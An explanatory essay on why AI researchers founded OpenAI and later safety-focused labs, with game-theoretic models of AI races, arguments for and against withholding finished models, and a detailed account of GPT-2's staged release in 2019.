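# Why researchers left OpenAI to found safety-focused labs, and why some labs held back finished models

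## OpenAI's founding purpose and its charter, 2015 to 2018

People who thought artificial intelligence (AI) could be catastrophic founded several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 because they did not want Google to build such systems alone. A group of OpenAI researchers left in late 2020, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Some of these companies have also withheld finished systems from the public or let only a few partners use them. Both choices need explaining, because someone who fears a technology can decline to build it, and a company normally sells a product it has paid to build. The people involved gave reasons at the time, some in private emails that are now public, and a few of those reasons can be checked against later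 events.

Most of these systems are language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Fortune (2025) likened this to the autocomplete in Google's products. Repeating this prediction produces answers, essays or computer code. Programmers set up a neural network, a mathematical structure with a very large number of adjustable values, rather than writing the prediction rules themselves. A training process then changes those values until the network's predictions fit the text it receives. Training on this scale takes thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). People in the field call this computing capacity "compute", and its cost explains a good deal of what OpenAI later did.

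A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time, and a frontier lab is an organisation that trains such models. When training ends, the lab can run the model on its own machines. Release is a separate step, in which the lab makes the model available to the public or to paying customers. A lab holds back a model if it has a usable one and does not release it, whatever the reason.

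We can judge a lab's decision to hold back a model by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the lab had released the model at once (the release comparison) or had never built it (the existence comparison). For OpenAI's founding, the existence comparison means considering whether AI would have developed more slowly, or more safely, if the whole organisation had never existed.

### A counterweight to Google

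On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology on behalf of the world. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

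The exchange became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he claimed that the company had betrayed its non-profit purpose. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the web forum LessWrong, brings together the court exhibits and the emails that OpenAI published in 2024. The two sides chose what to disclose, so the record has gaps. Still, the messages of 2015 and 2016 are better evidence of motive than anything either man has said since, because they predate the quarrel and their writers did not expect an audience. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits of his claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The case is heading to appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Musk v. Altman Fight Heads to Appeal With Core Claims Untested*).

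Google was the obvious rival because it owned DeepMind, a London company that many people regarded as the leading AI research organisation. Musk's distrust was partly personal. According to Robertson (2026), he told the jury in 2026 that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "species-ist", meaning someone who puts humans ahead of digital minds. Musk was a litigant recalling events more than ten years old, but his emails from the time are consistent with his account. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years.

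Two fears appear in these messages. One is that a careless developer will build a machine nobody can control, and the other is that a developer will keep control of the machine and gain power over everyone else. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, later described the goal to Musk as avoiding "an AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. A second lab is a natural remedy for concentrated power but a much less obvious one for carelessness, because competition gives every developer a reason to hurry.

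Before OpenAI was publicly announced, Altman's plans already allowed for building a technology and then withholding it. In June 2015 he proposed that safety "should be a first-class requirement" and that a board of five people (himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz) should decide how to use the technology when the right use was unclear. In November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

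OpenAI's public account of its purpose was more generous. In its announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company that did not need to make money for shareholders, would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, and would share any patents with the world. Donors had committed $1 billion. Musk had pushed for that figure because $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to the spending of Google and Facebook. According to the copy of the announcement that Conn (2015) published the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording a day later, but the version now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely".

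### Why the non-profit needed investors

OpenAI received far less than the headline figure its donors had pledged. It raised under $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors as a non-profit, according to an OpenAI blog post summarised by Fortune (2024). Its researchers were finding that results depended on the size of their experiments. Sutskever told Musk in June 2017 that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. A month later, he and his colleagues wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, and guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware in total. They estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI group, had about 100,000 GPUs.

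OpenAI's leaders and Musk agreed that summer to create a for-profit company, but then disagreed over who would run it. OpenAI (2024) states in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* that Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive. This is one party's account, published during the lawsuit, though the emails it reproduces support much of it. Brockman and Sutskever objected to Musk's control using the argument on which OpenAI was founded. They wrote that Musk feared Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief, could become a dictator through AGI, so it made no sense to create a structure in which Musk could become one. Musk left in February 2018. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had lost faith in OpenAI as a "serious counterweight" to DeepMind (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

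In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company inside the non-profit. Investors could earn a return, but only up to a ceiling. OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* justifies the ceiling on the grounds that without one, the company might chase unlimited profit and so "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". Altman and others maintain that OpenAI needed the change to raise large sums from investors, including Microsoft, according to Arab News' *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial*. As a result of the change, OpenAI answered to people who expected a return, and an unreleased model earns none. The ceiling limited how much investors could gain from a release but did not remove their interest in having one. When OpenAI later restructured again, the word "safely" disappeared from its mission statement, according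 to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

### The charter of 2018

After Musk left and before investors arrived, OpenAI published a charter, a one-page statement of principles. Dario Amodei, a researcher there who later co-founded Anthropic, believed he had contributed more to it than Brockman had, according to Mint. By then, OpenAI's stated purpose had become more specific. In 2015 it aimed to "advance digital intelligence", while the charter committed it to ensuring that AGI, defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", benefits all of humanity. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so.

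In the best-known passage of its charter, OpenAI said it feared that the last stretch of work before AGI would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." In such a race, developers move faster, and may spend less on safety, because each fears that a rival will get there first. OpenAI therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

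The charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously, and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The charter doesn't define "close". It gives only an example, that a typical condition "might be" a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years, and leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements". The condition is therefore looser than many retellings suggest.

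The charter also assigns no one to estimate the rival's chances or decide whether the rival is value-aligned. By default, that judgement would have fallen to OpenAI's own leaders, who would have been deciding whether to give up their own project. Altman's plan of November 2015 was more specific, since it required the board's consent for a dangerous release. The charter's word "agreements" also implies that the rival would have to accept OpenAI's help.

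A larger gap is that the promise covers a rival who is ahead and careful, but not one who is ahead and careless, which is how Musk saw Google in 2015. In that situation another passage of the charter applies. It says OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence AGI's effect on society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. A lab that trusts no other lab can therefore follow the charter faithfully and never stop competing.

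OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce how much research it published in future, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. At the time, it was publishing most of its research. It first acted on this expectation the following year, with the language model GPT-2.

In the 2023 statement, OpenAI repeated its promise to assist a rival as part of its argument that its structure gave it the right incentives. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 no longer include the promise. However, the charter page on OpenAI's website still carried the old clause that June.

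### Did founding OpenAI start a race?

Six days after OpenAI was announced, the blogger Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a long criticism that now reads as the standard statement of the case against openness. He imagined two developers. Dr. Good tests her system until she is confident it is safe, while Dr. Amoral skips the testing and so works faster. The hope had been that the best researchers would see the danger and all join Dr. Good, giving her enough of a lead to take her time. If she publishes her findings, she loses that lead, because anyone with a computer can use them, and the most careless developer sets the pace for everyone.

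Alexander said explicitly that this argument assumes a "hard takeoff", a jump from modest to superhuman ability too fast for anyone to correct mistakes along the way. It also assumes that powerful systems are hard to control. He granted that if AI improved slowly and stayed manageable, the main question would be who controls it, and that OpenAI's approach would make the most sense in that case.

The founders' public answer was that many AI systems in many hands would keep one another in check, much as the many decent people in a society restrain the occasional criminal. Altman and Musk had said this to the journalist Steven Levy, and Altman had added that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. In private, they were already prepared to share less. When a correspondent sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay on 2 January 2016, Sutskever replied to his co-founders that it would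 "make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He wrote that sharing everything was right for the short and perhaps the medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI did not tell donors and the public so plainly that it would publish less until it released its charter.

Publishing less deals with only half of the objection, because OpenAI was still one more competitor whether or not it shared anything. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an early post in the online discussion of AI risk, makes this argument. It starts from the premise that DeepMind was already the clear leader and considers what a second lab added. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took a bleaker view. The newsletter writer Eric Markowitz quotes him as saying of the day OpenAI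 launched, "That was the day I realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive this".

Altman's email of May 2015 contains the founders' answer to this second half, but the answer is weaker than it looks. Even if he was right that nobody could stop AI, it would still matter when AI arrived and how much care went into it, and a new lab can change both. The argument works only if OpenAI's entry improved the odds of a careful winner enough to outweigh the time lost. None of the published emails from 2015 and 2016 contains an estimate of this.

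The evidence from those first years is mixed on whether OpenAI sped up the field. OpenAI did behave like a competitor in a race. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind planned "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits, and the next day OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each, from a starting offer of $175,000. Two months later, Musk wrote that OpenAI would hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". By 2017, Sutskever and his colleagues were telling Musk that a lab working on safe AGI needed the best results every year and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". But Alexander himself reported in 2015, from conversations with people in the field, that the competition was already heating up, and a lab with 600 GPUs was hardly making a company with 100,000 move faster. If OpenAI sped up the field, most of that effect must have come after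 2018, when it had language models to show.

In July 2026 Musk told The Economist, in the interview *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and that this and the later founding of Anthropic had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention." He has an interest in criticising OpenAI, but here he was criticising his own decision to create it. He had made a similar decision in 2023, when he launched his own AI company, xAI. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that AGI looked likely to happen regardless, that one could be "a spectator or a participant", and that a world with one dominant AI company was undesirable. Altman had made the same case to him in 2015, when the dominant company was Google rather than OpenAI.

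## The argument for holding back a finished model

A lab that enters the field to make it more careful has to reconsider how to do that whenever it finishes a strong model. It can release the model and show everyone what is now possible, or withhold it and hope that rivals take longer to build one like it. Anthropic faced this choice in 2022, when it had a working chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

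Labs have three kinds of reason for holding back a finished model, and people often confuse them. A lab may worry that seeing the model will prompt rivals to race, that users will misuse it, or that it will behave unreliably whoever is using it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* also treats misuse and misbehaviour as separate problems with separate remedies.

| Reason | Would limited access for trusted users help? | When does the reason lapse? |
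|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a race | Only if the users keep quiet | When a rival releases something comparable |
| Misuse | Yes, if the lab chooses the users well | When safeguards work, or the same capability is freely available elsewhere |
| Unreliable behaviour | Partly, because fewer people meet the fault, but it remains | When the lab corrects the fault |

Severe misuse is a recent reason for holding back a finished model. In the April 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, but that it expected this to change soon. If OpenAI was right, a lab that held back a model before 2025 for fear of misuse either had lesser harms in mind, such as spam and fake news, or overestimated its model.

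Avoiding a race is the oddest of the three reasons because it can justify withholding a model that works well and that nobody would abuse.

### Six premises

The argument from race avoidance needs all of the following to be true, at least to some degree.

1. The lab's model is ahead of anything the public has seen. A comparable model already on sale would refute this. A comparable model inside a rival's offices would do nearly as much damage to the argument, because that rival has little left to learn.

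2. Release would show rivals and investors what is possible. This is the demonstration effect, and it does not require the lab to publish its methods. Once a rival knows that something works and that people will pay for it, the rival knows which of its own projects to fund. Records showing that rivals had already drawn this conclusion and set a launch date would count against the premise.

3. Rivals would then speed up. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, an overview of AI dangers, describes companies under pressure to answer a competitor's breakthrough with quick releases of their own (*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025)). The premise is wrong if rivals' budgets, hiring and launch dates stay as they were, or if rivals lack something that money cannot buy quickly, such as chips.

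4. Speed would cut into safety work. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, companies in this position often shorten the safety evaluations they had planned. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies a further loss: faster development leaves researchers less time to study systems at each level of capability before the next level arrives. Companies that launched sooner but tested for just as long, or that spent new investment on more safety researchers, would be evidence against this.

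5. Holding back postpones all of this. It does not if word gets out at once, or if a rival was about to release a comparable model anyway.

6. Somebody uses the time well. The lab might find and fix faults, or a government might prepare. If nobody can afterwards name a test, a safeguard or a rule that came out of the delay, the delay bought little. If the lab spent it training a stronger model, the delay may have made matters worse.

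There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such a contest. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up participants and had them repeatedly choose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each Unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was higher, and that a person's general taste for risk would predict their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

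Among 338 participants, the researchers then found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just done so or when they were behind. The second pattern fits the idea that seeing a rival ahead makes people careless, but the researchers looked for it only after their planned tests had failed, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. A setback in the game also hurt only the player who chose Unsafe, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone.

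### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the link between competition and carelessness mathematically. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

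A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and picks safety level *s*. The second team can overtake only by dropping its own safety below *s* − Δ, which gives it a success worth slightly less than *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore afford precautions only up to the point where these two are equal, which is

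*s* = Δ/*e*, with a maximum of 1.

When enmity is at its maximum (*e* = 1), a small lead of 0.1 gives the leader a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster. A large lead of 0.8 raises the safety level to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. If enmity is only 0.5, the small lead gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster, while the large lead lets the leader take every precaution and still win.

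Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster. The figures below follow from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60.0% |
| Only their own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

More teams usually make disaster more likely, which supports the complaint that OpenAI's founders added a competitor. But extra teams reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than corner-cutting. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At *μ* = 10, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%.

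In this table, disaster also becomes more likely as teams know more about capabilities, which is the result that most favours secrecy. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues found that this effect can reverse when enmity is low and capability matters little, so that teams are safer knowing one another's capabilities than knowing only their own.

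Applying the model to a held-back product takes some interpretation, because the teams in it never release anything and each chooses its safety level only once. Holding back could keep rivals ignorant, which moves two teams from the bottom row of the table towards the middle row, or it could delay their work and so widen the lead. Both benefits depend on the first powerful AI settling the contest for good. An ordinary chatbot doesn't settle it, so a lab that reasons this way about one is treating an early stage of the contest as the end.

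### Later models of information and risk

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Their contestants are states, and a state's chance of winning depends on its performance lead and on a number *m*, which they call decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time when *m* is 1 and about 99% when *m* is 50.

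States that learn one another's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close together and cut their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when races are highly decisive, meaning that even a slight lead is enough to win. A lab that keeps quiet to reduce danger should therefore believe that it is in such a race.

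In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They found that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms increases the share that goes to speed, and that a cautious public entrant can improve matters in some circumstances. OpenAI's founders might have made a similar argument for a non-profit, though investors soon had a stake in theirs.

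*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is the most direct challenge to secrecy. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances steadily at a slower rate *g*. Once the stronger firm's capability passes what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. The firms race if that risk is low, but self-interest alone can keep both to a safe pace if it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

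They then assume that a firm's new capability stays hidden for a period *L* before deployment. A firm that secretly abandons restraint gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices. If safety research moves at half of full speed (*g* = 1/2) and models stay hidden for six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. In the middle range of risk, firms continue to hold back only if the hidden period is short enough. A lab that conceals its best model may avoid provoking its rivals, but it also gives them reason to suspect that it is racing ahead.

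*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reached a related result for firms that can stop for good. If a firm learns only after a long delay that its rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If the firms also doubt each other's rationality, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. This implies that rivals can follow a lab in holding back a model only if they know it has done so.

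Rivals may also have less to gain from racing than they think. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can race or observe a moratorium. If there is no disaster, the country that loses the race receives 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. When *W* is small, losing is nearly as good as winning, so even a modest extra chance of disaster outweighs the gain from racing. A lab that exaggerates the winner's advantage therefore makes racing look more sensible than it is.

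Several of these models assume the last of the six premises. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, so more time is always useful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two equal contestants racing to AGI and also fixes the rate at which they learn to make the technology safe, though its discussion of limitations suggests letting them choose how much to invest in safety. With real labs, whether more time helps depends on how they use it.

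### A worked example

Suppose a lab finishes a model in month 0, and its only serious rival, working independently, would release a comparable model in month 9. If the lab releases at once, the race starts in month 0. If it holds back, there is an even chance that word leaks and the rival hurries to release in month 6. The race then starts in month 6 or month 9, an average delay of 7.5 months.

Compared with releasing the model, holding it back delays the race by 7.5 months. Compared with never building it, holding it back starts the race an average of 1.5 months earlier, because a model that doesn't exist can't leak and the race would otherwise start in month 9. The lab's claim that it delayed the race and a critic's claim that it hastened the race can therefore both be true.

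The 1.5 months is the probability of a leak (one half) multiplied by the time that a leak would lose (three months). Better security could reduce this to zero but no lower, so on timing alone, holding back a model can at best undo the harm of having built it.

The existence comparison can favour the lab only because of what the lab does with the model. On average, the lab has 7.5 months to study a system that nobody else can. What it learns has to be worth more than the 1.5 months lost, or about six days of delay for each month of private study. This includes only what the researchers could not have learned by spending the same time on older models.

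These numbers make the lab look better than they should, because they date the race from the rival's release. If the leak came in month 2, the rival's staff would already be cutting corners that month. Dating the race from when the rival starts to hurry moves the average start earlier, to month 5.5, and raises the loss compared with never building the model to 3.5 months.

Defenders of building usually reply, as Altman did in 2015, that if they do not build it, others will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) disputes this claim. The claim is true in the example, since the rival builds it on its own in month 9, but the 1.5 months are still lost.

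### Objections and replies

OpenAI's main objection to long delays is that they make the eventual change more sudden. Capability that exists but is not in public use is called an overhang, and the larger it grows, the bigger the jump when somebody releases it. In its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued for deploying successive systems as it builds them, a policy now known as iterative deployment. This would give people and governments time to adapt while the stakes were low. It would also let developers learn from real use, which OpenAI thought necessary because most expert predictions in the field had been wrong. Above all, OpenAI wanted to avoid situations in which the world has "one shot to get it right".

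Much of the argument for holding back a finished model depends on how AI progresses. In its later statement on safety and alignment, OpenAI contrasted a world where AGI arrives in one leap with a world where each system is somewhat more useful than the last. If progress comes in small steps, lessons from today's model carry over to the next one, and in OpenAI's words, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If a leap is coming, those lessons may not carry over, and earlier releases mostly speed up AI development. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, has objected to how the company applied this contrast to its own past. He argues that its gradual release of GPT-2 in 2019 was already iterative, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*.

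The argument for iterative deployment works well against hiding several generations of models, but less well against holding back a single model for a few months. After a delay like that, the public faces the same jump in capability it would have faced earlier, or a larger one if the lab has kept training and releases the successor instead. Early release also affects the size and timing of later jumps, since rivals who speed up in response will bring them sooner. OpenAI conceded in 2023 that "accelerating an unsafe race" was a downside of deployment that could one day make it change its plans. The money OpenAI earns from releases doesn't make its argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for support from people who don't profit from them.

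Leaks are a more practical objection. Employees change jobs, and investors expect to hear what they are paying for. A rumour can be worse than a release, because rivals may imagine something stronger than the real model. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, where uncertainty about Germany's progress helped put development ahead of safety. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. The reply is that a rumour is weaker evidence than a product, especially to an investor who wants to see paying customers. That is plausible and gives the lab a reason to expect some delay, but the lab cannot know how much.

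Holding back may also let a less careful rival take the lead. If the lab stops developing models as well as releasing them, it starts to fall behind immediately. If it keeps developing them, it keeps its technical lead at first but gives up revenue, users and influence over what the public expects. It may be able to manage this for a few months, but over years the lost revenue would leave it with fewer chips and staff, and it would then lose its technical lead too.

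Formal work has not settled whether a careful developer's lead makes everyone safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead always reduces the risk. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a trailing state that is weaker or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of that work, a wider gap raises the risk when hostility is high. A lab that wants to use its lead for safety therefore has to consider how desperate its rivals would be if they knew about the lead.

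Another objection is that secrecy leaves the public unprepared. Legislators cannot regulate systems they have never heard of, and citizens cannot object to them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists this among the harms of racing, since racing encourages secrecy and so makes public debate harder. A lab could address the objection by showing the model to governments and independent testers without releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing evaluators inside the companies to let rivals see one another's progress before deployment. This openness helps if rivals are willing to slow down together, but otherwise they learn what the lab was trying to hide.

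Finally, sceptics suspect that labs hold models back for publicity. Calling a model "too dangerous to release" flatters the lab that made it, and the lab gives up little by withholding it if it lacked the chips to serve customers or was not ready to launch. Outsiders cannot observe a lab's motive, but different motives predict different conduct. A lab that wants to avoid a race should keep quiet, because an announcement gives away much of what a release would. A lab that wants attention should announce the model and say how powerful it is, but a lab that fears misuse might also announce it, since others may need time to prepare. So a lab that boasts of a model it is withholding may be sincere about misuse, but it is hard to believe that its main aim was to avoid a race. If a lab kept quiet at the time and explained itself only later, it may have been avoiding a race, but it is equally possible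 that the product was not ready.

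## GPT-2: the staged release of 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 in the post *Better language models and their implications* and said it would not release the model. OpenAI quoted its charter's prediction that it would publish less and said this decision might be an early example.

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the values a model learns during training. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Given the opening of a news story, GPT-2 could continue it coherently for a page or more, but not reliably. Even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half its attempts were reasonable, and some samples described fires burning under water.

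OpenAI released a technical paper and a version of GPT-2 about 8% of the full size. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights (its trained parameter values). It promised to discuss the decision again in six months, but did not yet mention releasing larger versions. In May, it announced that it would do so through "staged release", in which a lab releases a model in steps and takes time between them to observe the effects.

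| Month in 2019 | Newly public version | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months and a template for sharing models with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

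OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so older accounts use those numbers.

### The reasons given in February

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and send spam and phishing messages. It called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Researchers in biotechnology and computer security had long debated when to publish dangerous findings, and OpenAI wanted AI researchers to start doing the same.

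Competition between labs is not among these reasons, and OpenAI did not act like a lab trying to avoid a race. It disclosed the model's size, explained that GPT-2 was its previous model with more than ten times the parameters and data, and predicted that more computing power and data would bring further gains. A rival who read this learned that scaling worked and roughly how to do it. The post ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs building such models.

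OpenAI thought about other labs mainly as possible publishers of similar models. It knew that some labs could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's full account of the release, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) conceded that before the announcement they had not known whether or how soon other labs would publish similar systems.

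Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, three of the seven people who signed the February post, later co-founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei also co-wrote the technical paper, and Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, co-wrote the full account and defended the decision in the press. These three and Sutskever, who also signed the post, had therefore taken part in withholding a model before founding their own companies.

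### What OpenAI learned while it waited

OpenAI gave four universities and research centres limited access to the larger versions of GPT-2. Under the sharing agreement that Solaiman and colleagues summarise, partners had to send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it. They also needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The partners' findings are useful, but their tests were not fully independent.

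Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch tested whether readers found GPT-2's news stories credible. In their early surveys, a person picked the most readable of the model's attempts to continue a New York Times article. *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), their paper on the work, dates the first round to 24 July 2019, with 125 readers for each story. Readers judged the selected stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The rate for the two larger versions was about 75%, statistically similar to that for real Times articles.

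Kreps and McCain then removed the human editor, because someone running a large disinformation campaign would not check every article. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of a Times report about a seized North Korean cargo ship. A program then removed stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added up each reader's ratings and converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10, on which a reader who answered 3 every time would give a 7.

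The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant, although the full model's best stories scored higher. One reader complained that a story from the 355-million-parameter version described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some readers suspected fake news, but none wrote that a machine might be the author.

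In its final release post that November, OpenAI said it was more inclined to release the full 1.5 billion parameter model because the gain in credibility over the 774 million version was small. But most of the increase in credibility had come with the 774 million version, which OpenAI had already released in August, two months before Kreps and McCain wrote up these results. A lab that asks at each stage only whether the next version is much riskier than the last can release every version without ever considering the total increase in risk.

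OpenAI's simple detector could distinguish the smallest version's text from human writing 88% of the time, but only 74% of the time for the full model, where guessing would give 50%. A better detector reached about 95%, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a practical system would need 99.9% to 99.99%. Suppose GPT-2 wrote a thousand of the million posts on a website. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both human and machine text would catch 950 of GPT-2's posts, but it would also wrongly flag 49,950 posts written by people.

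Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies further trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and the copies produced propaganda largely consistent with each ideology. An existing detector missed most of it. But the detector almost never flagged human writing, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same network would have been grounds for suspicion.

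OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing spam and phishing but nobody writing the code to do it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the announcement, so OpenAI's warning had attracted some of the people it was worried about. They acknowledged that forums reveal little about governments or skilled criminals. For most of the search, only the smaller versions were public, so the findings are also weak evidence about what people would have done with the full model.

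### The replications

In June 2019, four months after OpenAI's post, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a 1.5 billion parameter copy of GPT-2. According to his *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on it, while Google gave him free use of far more expensive hardware. He planned to release the model on 1 July unless someone showed him a convincing reason not to.

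After talking with other researchers, he decided not to release his copy. OpenAI helped him evaluate it, and it performed poorly. On one standard test of predicting words, it had a perplexity of 109, against 8.6 for the original. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.) In an *Addendum* he wrote that his model was probably less dangerous than the small version OpenAI had already published. He still withheld it, partly because somebody might have used it as a shortcut to a stronger model, and partly because releasing it would have undermined the case for caution that he now accepted. He described the decision as mostly symbolic, a way of making cooperation the default before somebody succeeded.

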